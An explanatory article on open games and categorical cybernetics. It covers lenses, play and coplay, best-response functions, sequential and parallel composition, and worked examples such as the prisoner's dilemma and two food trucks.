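# Open Games and Categorical Cybernetics as Compositional Frameworks for Agents

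## What problem are open games and categorical cybernetics meant to solve?

Open games are a mathematical framework for building the games studied in game theory out of smaller ones. An open game has unconnected inputs and outputs, somewhat like the pins on an electronic component, and a modeller joins several open games in sequence or side by side to make a larger game. Jules Hedges, a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde, worked out the first version in 2015 and developed it further with Neil Ghani, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn. Categorical cybernetics is the wider field that grew out of this work. Its researchers use the same mathematics, from category theory, to describe other processes that a controller steers, including machine learning and statistical inference.

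### Games and equilibria

Game theory is the study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Each player in a game has a set of possible moves. A strategy is a rule that assigns a move to everything the player might observe before moving. A strategy profile, usually written σ, is a list with one strategy for each player. Every profile leads to a payoff for each player, a real number that economists also call utility. In the classical theory, a rational player maximises this payoff.

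Write σᵢ for the strategy of player i, σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative against what the others are doing:

sᵢ is a best response to σ₋ᵢ when uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) for every strategy s′ of player i.

In a Nash equilibrium every player is already playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone:

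σ is a Nash equilibrium when σᵢ is a best response to σ₋ᵢ for every player i.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) uses the following payoffs, with the first player's payoff listed first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
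| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The first player does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for the second player, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Other games have several equilibria, or none. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, and there is no equilibrium unless the players may randomise.

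When players move in turn, Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition than it looks. Suppose the first player chooses x, and the second player sees x and then chooses y. A strategy for the second player is a whole function σ₂, with a reply σ₂(x) for each x that the first player might have chosen. Nash equilibrium requires only that the reply to the x actually chosen be a good one. The other replies never come into play, so they cost the second player nothing, however foolish they would be to carry out. Subgame perfect equilibrium closes this gap. A subgame is what remains of the game after some sequence of moves that all the players have seen, and the condition covers every one of them:

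σ is subgame perfect when, for every history h of moves, the part of σ that applies after h is a Nash equilibrium of the subgame that starts there.

In the two-move example, σ₂(x) must therefore maximise the second player's payoff for every x, including those the first player never chooses.

### A game as a single object

Both definitions refer to the whole game at once. To check whether one player's strategy is a best response, an analyst needs every other player's strategy and a payoff function defined on complete profiles. A game in normal form is such a function, in effect a large table. With twenty players and two moves each, the table has 2²⁰ rows, a little over a million, and each row holds twenty payoffs. A twenty-first player doubles the number of rows and adds a payoff to each. The other common format, extensive form, is a tree of all possible sequences of moves, and it too contains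 every player from the start. Ghani and colleagues call this approach monolithic.

Economists often model systems made of several parts, such as a market with competing sellers, buyers and suppliers of inputs. One part might be a firm that sells tyres to two rival car makers. Another might be the rivalry between the car makers, which an economist may well have analysed before. Classical game theory has no formal operation that combines these two analyses into one of the tyre and car markets together, so the modeller has to write down a new game and start again.

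In his doctoral thesis, *Towards compositional game theory*, Hedges (2016) compares this with programming. Early software had no level of organisation between the single instruction and the complete program. Programmers gradually introduced functions, classes and modules, and a team can now broadly understand a program of hundreds of millions of instructions because its members can understand the pieces separately. Nobody works with game-theoretic models of comparable size, which Hedges attributes to the lack of such intermediate pieces. In the summary of a later Foresight Institute talk, *Compositional Game Theory*, he again takes software engineering as the model, with games written as code and components that modellers can reuse.

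Computer scientists, more than economists, saw a problem here. Hedges writes in his thesis that he knew of no literature in game theory that came close to identifying it. Computer scientists already had composable games in a branch of logic called game semantics, but these are restricted to two players with exactly opposed interests, where most of the difficulties of economic game theory don't arise.

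### Compositional theories and emergent effects

The word "compositional" has an older use in the philosophy of language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* defines a language as compositional if the meaning of every complex expression depends only on its structure and on the meanings of its simple parts. Hedges applies the idea to behaviour, calling a theory compositional if the behaviours of the parts and the way they fit together determine the behaviour of the whole. He set this out in "On compositionality", an essay that began as a talk in Zürich in 2016 and became a section of his thesis. He also posted it on his blog, on 22 April 2017 according to the reading notes in Webb's *Compositionality* (2019). It circulated widely in September 2018, when the programming-language site Lambda the Ultimate discussed it.

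The essay also discusses systems other than games. An engineer designing an oil refinery can rely on what other engineers know about pumps and pipes, and a university employee can use a computer without knowing how the electricity bill gets paid. Both work with a part through an interface, a short description that leaves out how the part works inside. Hedges suspects that interfaces and compositionality amount to the same thing. The key property of an interface is that it stays roughly the same size as the system behind it grows, which is why he thinks compositionality is necessary for any work at large scale.

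He calls emergent effects the opposite of compositionality. An effect is emergent if it belongs to the whole but is not determined by the behaviours of the parts. Biologists understand single neurons well but groups of neurons poorly, and economists can understand two markets separately and still be surprised by how they interact. Game theory has many such effects. Ghani and colleagues point to the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose their own best move and reach a result that a single agent controlling both would have avoided. If the two play the game infinitely many times, cooperation can be an equilibrium, although it is not one in any single round.

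Compositionality is a stricter requirement than modularity, though the two are easy to confuse. A system is modular if it consists of parts that people can link together. Fabrizio Genovese, in a 2018 essay that Webb excerpts, calls a system compositional only if one can also predict what will happen after the parts are linked. By that test, much software is modular but not compositional. Squishy Computer's *Compositional components, emergent protocols* discusses the same distinction but questions whether compositionality is always desirable, since much of what makes living systems, economies and the internet interesting comes from emergence.

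Lambda the Ultimate's *On compositionality* (2018) raises a different objection, that the line between compositional and emergent systems is not sharp. In real software, details that an interface should hide sometimes affect the programs that use it. The entry also mentions that Linux kernel programmers use a jump instruction that normally ruins compositionality, but a mandatory coding style keeps its use under control. This seems right about engineering, and Hedges says in his thesis that compositionality comes in degrees. The objection is weaker against a mathematical theory, because one can state exactly which behaviours the theory covers and then try to prove that the parts determine them.

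The answer also depends on how much the description of a part includes, and Hedges came to game theory through this point. In the prisoner's dilemma, a record of what the first player did on one occasion does little to help predict what that player would do against another opponent or under other payoffs. A more useful description is a rule covering every situation the player could face. Each situation amounts to a function k that gives the player's payoff for each available move. Against a cooperator, k(cooperate) = 2 and k(defect) = 3. Against a defector, k(cooperate) = 0 and k(defect) = 1. The rule "choose a move with the highest k" selects defection in both cases. If both players follow this rule, mutual defection can be calculated from their rules and the payoff table, without any further information about the game as a whole.

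Programmers know this technique as continuation passing style. They give a piece of a program a function, called the continuation, that represents everything the rest of the program will do with the result. Hedges does the same for every part of a game, so the description of each part covers its behaviour in any surroundings, including those that contain the other parts. A description that covered all possible other games would be too large to handle, so Ghani and colleagues compress the surroundings into a context, which consists of a state that records what has happened so far and a single function that specifies how each move will be rewarded.

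Two utility maximisers taken together do not in general maximise anything, so a framework that treats a pair of players as the same kind of thing as one player has to allow parts that are not maximisers. Hedges accepts that some standard theory is lost as a result. For instance, strategic dominance, the property that makes defection better whatever the opponent does, has no general definition for open games. The older problems of game theory also remain. When a game has several equilibria, open games are no better than classical games at predicting which one the players will reach. The rules are still fixed in advance, which makes free negotiation hard to model, and all the players still have to know the structure of the whole game.

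### Boxes and wires

Category theory studies things that can be composed. A category consists of objects, which here serve as types of connection, and morphisms, which are processes from one object to another. If f goes from X to Y and g goes from Y to Z, then running f and then g gives a process g∘f from X to Z. A symmetric monoidal category also has an operation ⊗ that places processes side by side. If f goes from X to Y and f′ goes from X′ to Y′, then f⊗f′ goes from X⊗X′ to Y⊗Y′. "Symmetric" means that parallel connections may swap places. There is also an empty connection, I, and a process from I to I is a closed system, with no connections to anything outside it.

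A string diagram is a drawing of such processes. Each process is a box, and each object is a wire with a type. Two boxes fit end to end only if the types of the joining wires agree, but any two boxes can stand side by side. If two boxes in a row sit above two more in a row, one can read the picture as two sequences placed in parallel, (g∘f)⊗(g′∘f′), or as two parallel pairs placed in sequence, (g⊗g′)∘(f⊗f′). The axioms of a monoidal category make the two expressions equal, so the picture has one meaning regardless of the order in which it was assembled. For games, end to end means that one game follows another, and side by side means that the players move simultaneously. An ordinary complete game is a closed system, with no wires left unconnected. Unusually, some wires in the diagrams of open games run backwards, because moves go forward in time and payoffs come back to the players who made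 the moves.

### From selection functions to categorical cybernetics

The programme had two main sources. One was the theory of selection functions, which Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva developed from work in proof theory. A selection function, like the rule in the example above, takes a valuation of the options and returns an acceptable option or a set of them. Escardó and Oliva used selection functions to write very short programs that compute subgame perfect equilibria, even for certain infinite games. The other source was work that treats games as processes, including a 2009 paper by Dusko Pavlovic and a 2013 paper by Achim Blumensath and Winschel, who composed the dynamics of games but not their equilibria. Ghani and colleagues describe the open game as the result of combining the two, since selection functions supplied equilibria relative to an environment but were not strongly compositional.

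Hedges recalls that he developed almost all of the theory during two weeks in Mannheim in February 2015. He tested candidate definitions as Haskell programs before he wrote them as mathematics, and he says in the thesis that he still struggled to understand some of them intuitively. He completed the thesis in April 2016. The paper with Ghani, Winschel and Zahn appeared as a preprint the same year and in print in 2018. In the meantime, the computer scientist Jeremy Gibbons had noticed that open games are closely related to lenses, which programmers were already using to read and update parts of a data structure. A lens is a pair of functions, one that carries information forward and one that carries a response back.

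That observation widened the subject, because many processes besides games have a forward and a backward half. According to Capucci (2023), in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*, Hedges coined the wider field's name in 2019, after several years of work on games. Hedges first proposed the field and its name in a blog post, then restated the proposal in the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022). There he defines cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems and concedes that the word fell into disrepute after its advocates overclaimed in the 1960s and 1970s. His leading example of a two-way process is backpropagation, which trains a neural network by passing error signals back through its layers. Another is Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities in the light of evidence. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Foundations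 of Categorical Cybernetics*, gave the field a common form, a process that interacts in both directions with its environment and also with a controller. In a learning system, the controller may be an optimiser such as gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce error, while in a game it consists of the players.

How far these tools solve the original problem depends on what one hopes to derive from the parts. An analyst may want to know whether the equilibria of a large game follow from descriptions of its component games, and whether this holds for subgame perfect equilibrium as well as Nash equilibrium. A positive answer would not settle whether a group of goal-seeking players has a goal of its own that can be derived from its members' goals. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two simple rules completely determine the outcome, but a single maximiser of the players'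 joint payoff would choose a different one.

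## What is an open game, and how are two of them joined?

An open game contains a two-way process, called a lens, for each strategy profile its players might use, plus a rule that picks out the best responses. Most of the rules for joining games follow from the rule for joining lenses, which is simpler and doesn't involve players.

### Lenses

Let X, S, Y and R be sets. A lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) is a pair of functions:

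- a forward function v: X → Y
- a backward function u: X × R → S

The forward function turns an input x into an output y. Something outside the lens returns a response r. The backward function then combines r with the original x to produce a response s, which goes back to wherever x came from.

*Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) traces this structure to databases. Suppose x is a customer's record and v(x) is the phone number in it. If a clerk changes the number to r, then u(x, r) is the whole record with the new number in place. The backward function u takes x as well as r because the new number doesn't include the customer's name and address. In a database, R is the same set as Y, and S is the same set as X. In game theory, these sets must be allowed to differ, since y may be a move and r a payoff.

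In slides for a 2018 talk in Birmingham, Hedges describes the forward values as physical and the backward values as counterfactual. X and Y contain things that an agent can observe or choose, while R and S contain things that an agent can have preferences about. One of his examples is a decision process, in which a system moves from state to state under a fixed policy. From state s it moves to v(s) and yields an immediate reward p(s). If w is the value of being in the next state, the value of being in s is

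u(s, w) = p(s) + βw

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The state moves forward through this lens and the value moves backward.

Two lenses fit end to end if the sets in the middle agree. Let (v₁, u₁) go from (X, S) to (Y, R), and (v₂, u₂) from (Y, R) to (Z, Q). The composite lens goes from (X, S) to (Z, Q):

v(x) = v₂(v₁(x))

u(x, q) = u₁(x, u₂(v₁(x), q))

The forward part applies one function after the other. The backward part starts with a response q at the far end. The function u₂ takes q and the value that entered its own lens, y = v₁(x). Then u₂(y, q) gives a response r, and u₁(x, r) gives the final s. In the decision process, suppose two successive steps yield rewards of 10 and 20, the state after them is worth 100, and β = 0.9. The second step sends back 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110, and the first sends back 10 + 0.9 × 110 = 109.

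When three lenses are joined in a row, it doesn't matter which two are joined first. Both groupings give the same backward function, u₁(x, u₂(v₁(x), u₃(v₂(v₁(x)), t))), where t is the response at the far end. Hedges notes in the slides that this fact is important but not obvious. The formula uses x more than once, which causes no problems for ordinary functions but does for random ones. The probabilistic theory therefore replaces lenses with optics, in which a hidden memory links the forward and backward passes.

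Two lenses placed side by side run independently. Their inputs form a pair (x₁, x₂), their outputs form a pair (v₁(x₁), v₂(x₂)), and each response goes back through its own lens. CyberCat Institute's *Build Your Own Open Games Engine Bootcamp* implements both operations in a few lines of Haskell.

The set 1 has a single element, ∗. A lens from (1, 1) to (X, S) represents what has happened before a game. It amounts to an element of X, because its forward function picks one x and its backward function can only return ∗. A lens from (Y, R) to (1, 1) represents what will follow the game. It amounts to a function k: Y → R, because its forward function sends every y to ∗ and its backward function assigns each y a response in R.

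### The four parts of an open game

Ghani and colleagues define an open game G from (X, S) to (Y, R) as follows:

- Σ is a set of strategy profiles.
- P: Σ × X → Y is the play function.
- C: Σ × X × R → S is the coplay function.
- B is the best response function. It assigns a relation on Σ to every pair (x, k), where x is an element of X and k is a function from Y to R.

X is the set of possible observations and Y is the set of possible moves. R is the set of utilities the game may receive from outside, and S is the set of coutilities it may send back to whatever came before it. For a fixed profile σ, the play and coplay functions are the forward and backward halves of a lens. An open game is therefore a family of lenses, one for each profile, together with B.

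The play function may cover several players. Suppose a first player observes x and chooses a, and a second player observes x and a and chooses b. A profile is then a pair of functions (σ₁, σ₂), and the play function returns (σ₁(x), σ₂(x, σ₁(x))). From outside, this looks like one process that takes x and produces a pair of moves.

The pair (x, k) is a context. The state x records what happened earlier, and the continuation k gives the result of each possible move. Together they supply all the outside information needed to judge the game's strategies. The relation B(x, k) contains the pair (σ, σ′) when σ′ is a best response to σ in that context. If G has several players, each player's part of σ′ must be a best response when everyone else follows σ. A strategy profile that is a best response to itself is a fixed point of the relation and a Nash equilibrium relative to the context.

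In his thesis, Hedges explains why B needs both parts of the context. Without the state, the theory would still be logically sound, but nobody could write nontrivial examples in it. The continuation has to vary freely because the rule for joining games calculates new continuations that depend on the other players' strategies as well as the original payoff function.

An open game can also store only its equilibria instead of the full best-response relation. *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* (Atkey, Kupke and colleagues, 2021) does this for simplicity, and *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (2017) uses the same form. Hedges keeps the full relation because it makes finer distinctions between games and helps in proving that equilibria exist.

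The definition places no conditions on the four parts, so B need not reflect anyone's interests. It also does not refer to players, real numbers or maximisation. The connection to ordinary game theory comes from the small set of games that modellers start with and the rules for joining them.

### Coutility and the champagne example

Coplay is the least familiar of the four parts. Ghani and colleagues introduce it with the example of someone who receives a bonus with their salary and decides to buy a bottle of champagne. If the buyer goes to a wine shop, the connection between the choice and its result is immediate. The buyer could instead give money to a friend who knows a lot about champagne and ask him to get a bottle. The friend sees the bonus and the money, acts in surroundings that the description doesn't specify, and eventually hands over a bottle.

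The friend can be modeled as an open game. He observes the bonus and the sum of money, which together are an element of X. He chooses an action from Y and receives an element of R from the world in return. His coplay function determines which bottle, an element of S, he hands over. That bottle is the friend's coutility and the buyer's utility. More generally, when one game follows another, the later game's coutility becomes the earlier game's utility.

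Coutility needn't be a number. Ghani and colleagues point out that S could equally be a set of types of wine. Coutility also needn't behave like money, which one person has to give up for another to receive.

Hedges describes coplay as turning a utility in the future into one less far in the future. He admits that this doesn't explain why coplay should also depend on the observation and the strategy profile, for which he gives a technical reason. The counit, one of the basic games, returns its observation as a payoff, so coplay must take the observation as an input. When two games are composed in sequence, the second game's observation depends on the first game's strategy, so coplay must take the strategy profile as an input too.

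### The basic pieces

Modellers build larger games from three kinds of basic game. A decision represents one choice by one player. It goes from (X, 1) to (Y, ℝ), where ℝ is the set of real numbers, and its parts are:

- Σ is the set of all functions from X to Y.
- P(σ, x) = σ(x)
- C(σ, x, r) = ∗
- (σ, σ′) belongs to B(x, k) when k(σ′(x)) ≥ k(y) for every y in Y.

A strategy assigns a move to each possible observation, and it is a best response if the move it assigns to the actual observation maximises the continuation. The old strategy σ doesn't appear in the last condition because the game has no other player to respond to. Replacing the condition with another selection function gives a player with a different goal. The coplay function returns only ∗, so a decision by itself passes no information back to earlier players. A later player can still affect an earlier player's payoff through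 the wires that carry both moves to a payoff function.

A pair of functions f: X → Y and g: R → S also gives an open game, from (X, S) to (Y, R). It applies f on the way forward and g on the way back. Its only strategy is a best response in every context. Ghani and colleagues call such games strategically trivial. They reason that a profile should fail to be an equilibrium only because a player wants to change strategy, never because of one of these functions. Modellers use these games to represent payoff tables and to control what each player knows. For example, a function that copies a move lets two later players see it, and a function that deletes a move hides it.

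The remaining piece is the counit, which goes from (X, X) to (1, 1). Its forward function discards x and its backward function returns x. A payoff table produces numbers as ordinary forward output, and the counit sends them back to the players as payoffs. In a string diagram, the counit is a wire that turns around and runs backward. Bolt and colleagues combine a payoff function q: Y → R and a counit into one basic game from (Y, R) to (1, 1), whose coplay function returns q(y).

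If f is a function from X to Y, applying it to x before the counit gives the same result, f(x), as applying it to the returned value afterwards. Ghani and colleagues call this the counit law. It lets a modeller draw the payoff function on either side of the bend without changing the game.

### Why wires bend only one way

No lens can serve as a unit, the mirror image of a counit, when X has more than one element. A unit would go from (1, 1) to (X, X) and send a value arriving on a backward wire out on a forward wire. But the forward function of any lens from (1, 1) to (X, X) has only ∗ as input, so it always produces the same element x₀, and the backward function discards whatever arrives. Joining a unit to a counit in an S-shape should be equivalent to a straight wire, which carries every x unchanged. With this lens in place of the unit, the output would always be x₀.

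For games, this reflects the direction of time. A player can choose a move because of a later payoff, but can't observe that payoff before choosing. Ghani and colleagues take the missing unit as a sign that game theory treats past and future differently.

They also compare lenses with the geometry of interaction, a construction from logic. Processes there are functions from X × R to Y × S, so the forward output y may depend on the response r. Joining two such processes can create a loop in which each value depends on the other, and resolving it requires an extra operation called a trace. Lenses don't need a trace because the whole forward pass can finish before the backward pass starts. The circularity of Nash equilibrium, where every player replies to every other, appears only in the best response relation.

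### Joining games in sequence

Let G₁ be an open game from (X, S) to (Y, R), and let G₂ be an open game from (Y, R) to (Z, Q). Their sequential composite G₂∘G₁ goes from (X, S) to (Z, Q). A strategy profile for it is a pair (σ₁, σ₂), with one profile for each game. Play and coplay follow the rule for lenses:

P((σ₁, σ₂), x) = P₂(σ₂, P₁(σ₁, x))

C((σ₁, σ₂), x, q) = C₁(σ₁, x, C₂(σ₂, P₁(σ₁, x), q))

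For best responses, suppose the composite is in a context (x, k), where k goes from Z to Q. Then (σ₁′, σ₂′) is a best response to (σ₁, σ₂) when both of these conditions hold:

- In G₁, σ₁′ is a best response to σ₁ in the context (x, k₁), where k₁(y) = C₂(σ₂, y, k(P₂(σ₂, y))).
- In G₂, σ₂′ is a best response to σ₂ in the context (P₁(σ₁, x), k).

The function k₁ gives what the players in G₁ would get for choosing any move y, if the players in G₂ keep to σ₂. To compute it, we first run G₂ from y with the profile σ₂, which gives the outcome P₂(σ₂, y). We then apply k to this outcome to find the response from the world outside, and pass that response back through the coplay function of G₂. In the champagne example, k₁ assigns to each sum of money the bottle that the friend would bring back for it. In terms of lenses, k₁ is the lens for σ₂ followed by k.

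G₂ keeps the continuation k, and its new state comes from running G₁ with σ₁. Each game thus gets its own context, which accounts for the other game. The continuation k₁ covers every move that G₁ might make, but the condition on G₂ concerns only the state that σ₁ actually produces. The fixed points are therefore Nash equilibria and need not be subgame perfect.

Calculating k₁ from inside the composite is one of the main advances over earlier work. Researchers had already composed selection functions in sequence, but *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) criticises that method for making the modeller supply the first game's utility function from outside. When players move in sequence, that utility depends on what the later players do.

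The basic rule also hides the middle move y, which passes from G₁ to G₂ and does not appear in the output. In most textbook games, payoffs depend on every move, so the modeller copies y, sends one copy to the next player and keeps the other for the payoff function.

### Joining games in parallel

Now let G₁ go from (X₁, S₁) to (Y₁, R₁), and G₂ from (X₂, S₂) to (Y₂, R₂). In their parallel composite G₁⊗G₂, each observation, move, utility, coutility and strategy profile is a pair, with one component from each game. Its play and coplay functions apply those of the two games separately.

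The two games still affect each other through the continuation. A continuation for the composite is a function k that takes a pair of moves and returns a pair of utilities. To find the continuation for one game, hold the other game's play fixed:

k₁(y₁) = the first component of k(y₁, P₂(σ₂, x₂))

k₂(y₂) = the second component of k(P₁(σ₁, x₁), y₂)

Then (σ₁′, σ₂′) is a best response to (σ₁, σ₂) in the context ((x₁, x₂), k) when σ₁′ is a best response to σ₁ in (x₁, k₁) and σ₂′ is a best response to σ₂ in (x₂, k₂). This rule covers only changes to one side's move at a time, as in the definition of Nash equilibrium.

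### The prisoner's dilemma from its parts

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The game requires two decisions and a payoff function. Each player observes nothing beforehand, so each decision goes from (1, 1) to ({C, D}, ℝ), and a strategy is a move. The payoff function q takes both moves and returns the payoffs given earlier: 2 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

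Placing the two decisions in parallel gives an open game from (1, 1) to ({C, D} × {C, D}, ℝ × ℝ). It has four strategy profiles but no payoffs yet, so it could equally become matching pennies or any other game with two players and two moves each. The payoff function and a counit together form a second game, from ({C, D} × {C, D}, ℝ × ℝ) to (1, 1). Joining the first game to the second in sequence leaves no wires open, and the only possible context is the trivial one.

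The sequential rule comes first. The payoff game has one strategy, which is always a best response, so it adds no condition. Its coplay function returns q(y₁, y₂), so q becomes the continuation for the pair of decisions. The parallel rule then splits q into a continuation for each player:

k₁(y₁) = q₁(y₁, σ₂)

k₂(y₂) = q₂(σ₁, y₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two players' payoffs. The table gives both continuations for each of the four profiles.

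| Current profile (σ₁, σ₂) | k₁(C), k₁(D) | k₂(C), k₂(D) | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | (D, D) |
| (C, D) | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | (D, D) |
| (D, C) | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | (D, D) |
| (D, D) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (D, D) |

In the second row, the first player cooperates and the second defects. Since the second player is defecting, the first player would get q₁(C, D) = 0 from cooperating and q₁(D, D) = 1 from defecting. Since the first player is cooperating, the second player would get q₂(C, C) = 2 from cooperating and q₂(C, D) = 3 from defecting. The best response is therefore D for both players. The same is true in every other row, but (D, D) is the current profile only in the last row, so mutual defection is the only fixed point.

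A modeller can change one part of this game and keep the rest. If a machine that always cooperates replaces the second player, the machine is modelled as a strategically trivial game with the constant output C. The remaining player then has the same continuation as in the first row of the table, and the only equilibrium is to defect. If the payoff table changes instead, the same two decisions can make a different game. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020) builds matching pennies this way, from two identical one-player games in parallel. Matching pennies has no non-random equilibrium, which in open-game terms means that no profile is a fixed point.

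The sequential version of the dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, shows why continuations have to depend on strategies. The second decision now goes from ({C, D}, 1) to ({C, D}, ℝ), and a copying function sends the first move to both the second player and the payoff table. The first player's continuation becomes k₁(x) = q₁(x, σ₂(x)), which depends on the second player's whole strategy σ₂.

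| Second player's strategy | k₁(C) | k₁(D) | First player's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 3 | D |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | D |
| Copy the first move | 2 | 1 | C |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 3 | D |

The first player's best move against a copier is to cooperate. But a second player who sees C gets 2 by copying it and 3 by defecting, so copying isn't a best response to cooperation. The second player's best reply to either move is D. Of the four strategies in the table, only "always defect" plays D in reply to the first player's best move against it. The only fixed point is therefore for the first player to defect and the second player to always defect.

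The same pieces can model the tyre maker and the two car makers. The tyre maker is a decision that produces a price x, and the car makers are two parallel decisions that each receive a copy of x. If the car makers follow strategies σ₁ and σ₂, the tyre maker's continuation maps each price x to the profit that results when the car makers produce σ₁(x) and σ₂(x). The pair of car makers is itself an open game, so a modeller can reuse it with a different supplier.

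These examples still rely on one payoff function that takes every player's move. With twenty players, that function would be as large as the normal form, so splitting the players into separate boxes would barely shrink the description. The description shrinks more when the payoffs also split into smaller functions, as in network games, where each player's payoff depends only on their own move and those of nearby players. *Compositional modelling of network games* (2020) shows how to assemble any game of this kind from open games.

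### The main theorems

Ghani and colleagues prove that open games form a symmetric monoidal category. Its objects are pairs of sets, its morphisms are open games, and its monoidal unit is (1, 1), where 1 is a one-element set. This structure makes string diagrams of open games unambiguous.

For three games in a row, the main step is to check that each game has the same context under either grouping. The middle game's state, for example, always comes from running the game before it, and its continuation comes from running the game after it. The contexts match because lens composition is associative. Bolt and colleagues make a similar check for three games in parallel. The first game's continuation is the same whether one fixes the other two games' play together or one at a time.

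The two groupings produce different sets of strategy profiles, one with profiles of the form ((σ₁, σ₂), σ₃) and the other with profiles of the form (σ₁, (σ₂, σ₃)). These carry the same information but are not equal, so Ghani and colleagues treat two open games as the same if their strategy profiles correspond one to one and the correspondence preserves play, coplay and best responses.

This can make quite different games equal. For example, suppose a single player chooses a number from 1 to 4 and receives that number as a payoff. This game has four profiles, and choosing 4 is always the best response. The prisoner's dilemma also has four profiles, and (D, D) is always the best response. The two therefore count as equal closed games, although the first has one player and the second has two. Ghani and colleagues regard this as a technical side effect. Bolt and colleagues use a looser criterion,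 which also treats a game as equal to a copy of itself in which every strategy appears twice. In *Morphisms of open games* (2017), Hedges instead keeps the different versions separate and records the maps between them, which requires a more complicated structure called a double category.

It takes a lot of work to prove, for each new variant of open games, that the games form a category. Atkey and colleagues split the proof into stages to make this easier. They start with lenses, add the equilibrium condition, and then add the strategies. Someone who changes one stage needs to recheck only that stage.

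Open games could form a category without having much to do with game theory, so Ghani and colleagues prove separately that composite open games agree with classical ones. For simultaneous games, they put n decisions in parallel and use any payoff function q as the continuation. The resulting best response relation is the classical one, and its fixed points are the Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. For sequential games of perfect information, they add one decision at a time and give each new player a copy of all the earlier moves. The best responses again match the classical ones, including at strategy profiles that are not equilibria.

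The sequential theorem assumes that the players move in the same order, with the same moves available, however the game goes. Hedges notes that this excludes some standard examples, such as the market entry game, in which an established firm makes a decision only if a competitor enters. Ghani and colleagues say that removing the restriction generally requires further ways of joining games. In the 2018 slides, Hedges states more broadly, without proof, that the closed games built from decisions and zero-player games by the two composition rules correspond to the strategy profiles and non-random Nash equilibria of all finite-depth extensive form games, including those in which players can't see every earlier move.

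## In what sense can equilibria be computed from the parts?

The joining rules work on whole open games, each of which includes a best response function that covers every possible context. Knowing only which strategies are equilibria in one context is not enough to apply the rules, and no other rule could make up for the missing information.

At the start of *A compositional approach to economic game theory*, Ghani and Hedges (2016) ask whether an optimal strategy for a game G must be part of an optimal strategy for a larger game built from G and another game H, and they answer "not necessarily". The 2018 version, co-written with Winschel and Zahn, makes the converse point that the equilibria of a composite game need not be made up of equilibria of its components. The difficulty was also obvious to economists. Ghani and Hedges recall that one econometrician at a talk on the work exclaimed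 "This can't be done!" and that another called it "a conjuring trick".

### Two food trucks

Both problems appear in a small game. Two food trucks can each park at site A or site B. A truck that has a site to itself earns 3 at A and 2 at B. If both trucks choose the same site, they split its earnings equally.

| | Second truck at A | Second truck at B |
|---|---|---|
| First truck at A | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 2 |
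| First truck at B | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If either truck were the only one in town, its continuation would be k(A) = 3 and k(B) = 2, and parking at A would be the only equilibrium. Combining these two equilibria gives (A, A), which is not an equilibrium of the joint game because either driver could move to B and earn 2 instead of 1.5. The joint game has two equilibria, (A, B) and (B, A). In each, one driver parks at B, which neither would choose alone.

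Now suppose that the first driver always parks at A out of habit. As an open game, this driver has the same two strategies as a payoff maximiser, but the best response is A in every context. With no other truck in town, the habitual driver and the maximiser have the same equilibrium. With the second truck, the game with the habitual driver has only the equilibrium (A, B), while the game with the maximiser also has (B, A).

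The difference is clearer if the second driver also parks at A out of habit. The first truck's continuation is then k(A) = 1.5 and k(B) = 2, so a maximiser moves to B and a habitual driver stays at A. Someone who had watched each type of driver only in an empty town could not have predicted this. So the fact that two components have the same equilibria in one context doesn't justify swapping one for the other.

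### What composes

The function from contexts to best responses composes if it comes with the play and coplay functions. Given these three functions for G₁ and G₂, the joining rules determine the corresponding three for the composite. This also works if the modeller stores only equilibria, as long as they store a set for each context instead of a single set.

Each game's context depends on how the other game plays, so the equilibrium conditions alone are not enough. Finding the first truck's continuation requires knowing where the second truck parks, which a list of the second driver's best responses doesn't include. Atkey and colleagues note that equilibrium conditions have no composition operation of their own and can be composed only together with the lenses.

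In *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, Ghani (2025) writes the agreement with classical game theory for two players who move at the same time as Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax, where argmax selects the options with the highest payoff. Nash equilibrium thus follows from a description of one player and a rule for putting players side by side. The calculation is the same if the two components are themselves large games, and Ghani and Hedges stress that it does not require looking inside them.

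### Why one state and one function are enough

Ghani and Hedges note that the other games a component might meet are too numerous to form a set. They can all be compressed into a state and a continuation because very different surroundings can produce the same context. Suppose there is only one truck, but a landlord charges a fee of 1.5 for site A and nothing for site B. The driver would keep 1.5 at A and 2 at B. A rival parked at A would produce the same continuation, so a maximiser should go to B in both cases, and the analyst doesn't need to know which case holds.

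This requires R, the set of utilities, to contain everything the driver cares about. If the driver resents losing money to a rival but doesn't mind paying rent, a number isn't enough. The modeller must enlarge R so that each result also records who took the rest of the money. Once R is large enough, the compression loses nothing relevant to the driver's choice.

### When one component can replace another

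Two components are interchangeable in any larger game if they have the same play, coplay and best responses in every context, because the rules for joining components use only these.

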